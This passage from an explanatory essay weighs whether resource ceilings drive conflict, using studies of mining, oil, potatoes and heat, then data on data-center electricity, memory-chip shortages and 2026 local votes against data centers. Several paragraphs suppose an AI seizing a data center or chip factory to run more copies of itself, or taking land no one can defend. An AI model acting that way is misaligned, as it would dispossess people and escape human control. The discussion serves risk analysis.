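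That broad measure matters because protests and riots are far less serious than war. *Concession Stands* (Christensen 2019) found that protests and riots became about twice as likely after commercial mining began in an area, but rebel activity did not increase. This result may be compatible with the earlier finding, since opening a mine differs from a rise in the price of what it produces.

Violence also depends on who else can use the deposit. *Mining Competition and Violent Conflict in Africa* used machine learning to predict where the geology would let people dig by hand. Near industrial mines, price rises affected conflict about three times as much in those places as where only heavy machinery would work. A summary of the study attributes 31% to 55% of mining-related conflict to competition between industrial and small-scale miners. By analogy, humans and AI systems would be more likely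 to clash over farmland that could hold solar panels than over an asteroid. This supports the idea that they could avoid conflict by using different places, at least while there are enough places for both.

The most worrying parallel with AI comes from Berman and colleagues, who found that after a rebel group captured a mining area, its fighting elsewhere roughly tripled. They think this is because minerals pay for weapons and recruits. An AI that seized a data center could run more copies of itself on the machines without having to buy weapons or recruit anyone. Rebels struggle to exploit resources that need engineers and heavy equipment, but an AI might find it easier to run a chip factory than to dig for diamonds. A captured resource could therefore strengthen an AI faster than it strengthens a militia, and this would be as true in a growing economy as in a stagnant one.

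### Oil near borders

Rebels are also an imperfect comparison because they have to persuade individuals to join, while governments already have armies. Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner (2015) studied disputes between neighboring countries since the Second World War, using the distance from each border to the nearest oil. Conflict was more likely if only one country had oil, especially if the oil was near the border, where an invader could easily reach it. In the latter case, the two countries were more than three times as likely to fight as a pair with no oil. When both had oil, the risk was higher if one country's fields were much closer to the border than the other's.

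This is closer to the situation of a powerful AI deciding whether to take something. Conflict between these pairs of countries depended on how valuable the prize was and how easily one side could seize it, and the countries did not need to be poor or stagnant. For an AI, the equivalent of oil at the border might be a power plant it already operates. The evidence about exposure also fits Goldstein's worry that an AI with no cities has less to lose than humans do.

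But the comparison with AI has a weakness that more data on oil would not fix, because an AI may have none of the restraints that governments face. A government that invades its neighbor usually has to worry about its allies, satisfy voters or generals, and rely on soldiers who may refuse to go. Those restraints are part of the reason most countries with oil near a border are at peace.

### Crowding, potatoes and heat

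Evidence over longer periods comes closer to testing a resource ceiling. In the 1940s, new drugs and insecticides cut deaths from infectious disease, and populations grew fastest in the countries where those diseases had killed the most people. Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson and Simon Johnson found that these countries also had more conflict over the next 40 years. They think the most likely reason is that more people were competing for scarce resources in poor economies. Healthier people should also have been more productive, so it is hard to explain the result only by people having less to lose by fighting.

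The potato, which Europeans brought from the Americas, produced more food from the same land. Murat Iyigun, Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian mapped battles in Europe, the Near East and North Africa from 1400 to 1900 and compared places that were more and less suitable for growing potatoes. The new crop reduced conflict, mostly civil conflict, for about two centuries. This is probably the closest thing in human history to an experiment in raising a resource limit, and it supports the view that limits cause conflict. With AI, the benefit might be much shorter, because AI workers could multiply until they used up the extra resources within a few years.

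Heat is the limit that would affect humans and computers most differently. Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel (2013) combined 60 studies and concluded that a shift of one standard deviation toward hotter weather or more extreme rainfall typically increased conflict between groups by 14%. Halvard Buhaug and many colleagues objected to how the studies were chosen and combined, and found much weaker evidence when they did this differently. Even if the 14% figure is right, it comes from ordinary variations in climate, so we can't infer from it what people would do if machines were warming the planet by several degrees and could stop.

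### Growing up in a growing economy

People may also fight because of what they believe about the economy. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 Americans about zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains usually come at another's expense. People whose families had moved up economically were less likely to think this way. Across countries, people who lived through faster growth in their first 20 years were also less likely to think this way.

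These are correlations, and countries that grow quickly differ in many other ways. But the pattern is plausible, since people who have watched nearly everyone get richer have seen that one person's gain need not be another's loss. It suggests that a long stagnation would produce a generation more inclined to see AI's gains as their own losses.

It is less clear how zero-sum thinkers would respond to AI. In the American survey, they were more likely to support both redistribution and restrictions on immigration. The equivalent policies for AI might be taxing its owners and limiting how many AIs there are, and either could make dispossession less likely. The danger is that people who expect to lose anyway might decide to attack while they still can, as in the theory of preventive war. No survey has measured how zero-sum beliefs affect that decision.

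### Six centuries of war deaths

The long record of war gives only weak evidence that growth makes people peaceful. Yearly deaths in conflict fell as a share of world population between 1400 and 2000, by a little under half per century on average. But this trend explains only about 8% of the variation from year to year, and for much of the period there was hardly any economic growth that could have caused the decline. The two world wars, which together killed tens of millions of people, began among industrial countries that had become far richer over the previous century.

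The decades since 1945 look more peaceful, but they may be weak evidence that the risk of war has fallen. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb point out that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so a quiet period is little guide to the risk of the next one. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that 70 years without a war between great powers would not be statistically surprising even if the underlying risk had not changed. Nuclear weapons also arrived at the start of this period, and with only one history to study, it is hard to separate their effect on peace from that of growth.

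### Losses that conflict records miss

Nearly all of this evidence is about fighting. The records that Miguel and colleagues used leave out fighting that involves no government, such as clashes between herders in northern Kenya. They would also leave out an AI takeover so fast that nobody fought back, or AI-run firms outbidding people for land.

Studies of war mostly cover groups that can hurt each other, because a side that knows it will lose often gives in without fighting. They can help explain why such groups fight, but a very powerful AI might face no one capable of fighting it. A limit to growth could then leave the number of conflicts unchanged while people lost most of what they had.

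Histories of settlement are a better guide to that danger, and they don't suggest that growth prevents it. Native Americans lost most of their remaining land in the nineteenth century, when the United States economy was growing by about 4% a year. The settlers had plenty of opportunities elsewhere, but railways and rising demand for crops gave them more reason to take the land.

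## Competition between AI and people for electricity, chips and land today

AI companies are expanding quickly into places where people already live, though they buy the land rather than seize it. They also need electricity and memory chips sooner than anyone can build the power plants and factories to supply them. This is the closest present case of AI and people competing for a limited supply, but it is imperfect because the buyers are companies acting for their owners and customers, not AI systems with their own goals. Many of the people who pay higher prices as a result also use AI.

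### How much electricity data centers use

The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projects about 950 in 2030, or 3% of world demand. The 2030 figure is an average of about 0.11 TW, less than a ten-thousandth of the 1,200 TW at which waste heat would seriously warm the planet, so data centers are far from a physical limit.

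Data centers use a much larger share of the electricity supply in some places. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. On the central estimate, they would account for a third of the growth in US demand over those six years. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, they already use over 20% of the electricity.

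AI's electricity use has kept growing despite better efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The number of users roughly tripled, and some newer uses, such as making videos or running agents, take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

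### What data centers have done to household bills

Researchers disagree about whether data centers have raised household electricity prices. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised household rates by 2.1%. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered the average household's rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024.

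Companies may build data centers where they expect power to stay cheap, which would hide any price increases the data centers cause. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues compared states by the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave them. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which mostly follow those highways, but such an old plan should have little direct effect on electricity prices now. However, highways also attract factories and warehouses, which could lower rates in the same way. The study controls for population and economic output, but that may not be enough. Two of its three authors also work for EPRI, a research group that utilities own.

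Other estimates are close to zero. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 42 utilities and found that new data centers added $1.70 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours (working paper described in Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). That was about 4% of the total price increase between 2020 and 2025. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect on bills when it compared whole utilities.

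If the electricity supply had been fixed, the effect on prices would have been far larger. In the short run, a 10% price rise cuts electricity use by only about 1%. Data centers' share of US electricity rose by more than two percentage points between 2019 and 2024, so with a fixed supply, everyone else would have had to use over 2% less. That would have required a price rise of more than 20%, and none of these studies found an increase close to that.

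A new data center can lower household electricity prices, because much of a household's bill pays for power lines and plants that cost the same however much electricity people use, and a large new customer can help pay for them. If a utility sells 1 million megawatt-hours a year and a data center buys another 200,000, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls by a sixth, provided the utility doesn't have to build more. If it does, prices can rise instead.

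| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Generation cost per megawatt-hour | Average price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $60 million | $40 | $100 |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $60 million | $42 | $92 |
| Utility has to build plants and lines | $90 million | $42 | $117 |

The average price falls if each extra megawatt-hour costs less than the old average of $100 to supply. In this example, the utility could spend almost $10 million a year on new construction before the average price rose.

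Local differences in spare capacity may explain some of the disagreement. Meeks and colleagues found smaller price increases where utilities began to use their equipment more fully. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could reverse if shortages of turbines and transformers make new capacity expensive.

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that by 2025 data centers had raised the wholesale prices utilities pay for electricity by 6.9% nationally and by 15% in northern Virginia. About half of the extra money that generators received was extra profit for owners of plants that would have run anyway. A shortage therefore moves money from electricity buyers to power plant owners, whatever AI does with the electricity.

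Data centers could raise household electricity costs more in the future. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, they would raise household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 9% of the average US price in July 2026. New gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Companies don't build everything they announce, so the actual increase may be smaller.

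Households can also end up paying for equipment that data centers need. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centers paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents paid most of the rest. One reason is that many utilities divide costs according to past consumption, and planned data centers have none. This problem comes from the billing rules, which regulators could change without an increase in electricity production.

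### Phones and the memory shortage

AI has affected the price of phones much more than the price of electricity. The same manufacturers supply the memory for phones, computers and AI chips. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. It expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29%, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC also expects phone and PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026, and to fall again in 2027.

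People who buy cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. This drop may explain part of the 29% rise in the average price, because the average rises when fewer cheap phones are sold, even if other phones cost the same. Many people who would have bought a cheap phone will probably pay more or keep their old one, so the number left without a phone should be smaller than the 353 million drop in sales.

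Still, this is a clear case of AI companies outbidding people peacefully. Memory makers sold to the customers who would pay most, and nobody seized property or broke a contract.

AI companies could outbid households for electricity in the same way if the supply were fixed. Suppose an AI chip costs $40,000, lasts five years and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling. The chip costs $8,000 a year, and its electricity costs about $1,050 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity prices doubled, the chip's total annual cost would rise by only about 12%, while a household's electricity bill would double. That is why Noah Smith makes an exception for energy when he argues that people will keep well-paid jobs.

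### Land, water and the votes of November 2026

People can vote against data centers as well as bid against them. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reported, using CNBC's count, that voters sided against the data centers in nearly every one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. In a survey reported by the journalist Lauren Cross, rural residents were more worried than other Americans about electricity costs and the loss of farmland.

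Data centers need little land by global standards. If solar panels supplied all the electricity that the IEA projects data centers will use in 2030, at 36 watts per square meter, they would cover about 3,000 square kilometers, equal to roughly a five-thousandth of the world's cropland. Data centers' direct water use is also modest at the national level. In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers had directly consumed about 66 billion liters in 2023, or half a liter a day for each American. Power plants use more water than this to generate the data centers' electricity.

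A data center can use a large share of a town's water even if it uses a tiny share of the country's, so national averages can hide local shortages. Residents may find their wells running low or see a neighbor sell a farm to a developer. Most of the disputes are about particular places, and growth elsewhere doesn't add land next to the same power line.

The votes give people leverage over AI companies that does not depend on being rich or useful to them. A company that can easily outbid a town's residents for land still needs permission to build on it. Companies have also made concessions. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect people from higher electricity bills, and by October more than 300 organizations had joined, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Anthropic promises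 to pay for any increase in consumer prices that its data centers cause. Such promises protect people better if regulators write them into electricity contracts before construction starts, while the company still needs something from the town.

A town has less control over electricity prices than over land. Kay and colleagues find that trade in electricity spreads the price effects to regions with few data centers. The Cornell researchers found that people in Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey partly pay for grid upgrades caused by data center growth in Virginia. A town could therefore vote to keep a data center out and still pay more for electricity because the company built it somewhere else.

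Many US data center developers plan to generate their own power from gas instead of waiting for a grid connection, and satellite images suggest that work has begun at about a fifth of these projects. This avoids the need for the grid operator's approval, but developers still need land and permits, and burning gas on site gives neighbors another reason to object.

All of this leverage depends on companies obeying the law, and an AI that could seize and defend land wouldn't need voters' approval. The ballot measures are therefore good evidence that people can restrain AI companies through politics, but they provide little evidence about Mohseni's case, in which an AI doesn't need people and people can't harm it.

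### Why a shortage differs from a ceiling

Today's shortages exist because factories and power plants take years to build. Orders for gas turbines jumped 70% in 2025, and Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that new ones now take about six years to arrive. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which is used in AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Norway's grid operator paused new reservations for data centers in November 2026 while it worked out new rules. In each case, supply can still grow, and high prices give suppliers a reason to expand it. At a physical limit, higher prices could not increase supply.

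A temporary shortage gives a rival less reason to fight, because it can wait. Suppose controlling a memory factory is worth an extra 5 units a year while memory is scarce, and each year's gain is worth 10% less than the previous year's. The total gain is worth 13.6 units if the shortage lasts three years and 50 if it lasts forever. A rival that would lose 20 units by fighting would come out ahead only if the shortage were permanent.

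A series of temporary shortages could look much like a permanent one, though. Smith and colleagues' central estimate is that US data centers will use 3.4 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, so their electricity demand would more than triple while a utility waited six years for a turbine ordered in 2024. Fast growth causes this kind of scarcity, whereas the argument about limits and conflict concerns scarcity caused by the end of growth.

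If AI's demand stopped growing, supply could catch up, and phones would probably get cheaper. But a sudden stop could make electricity more expensive. In the earlier example, the utility built plants and lines that raised its fixed costs to $90 million a year. If the data center then closed, the remaining customers would have to cover those costs alone, and the average price would rise from $117 to $130.
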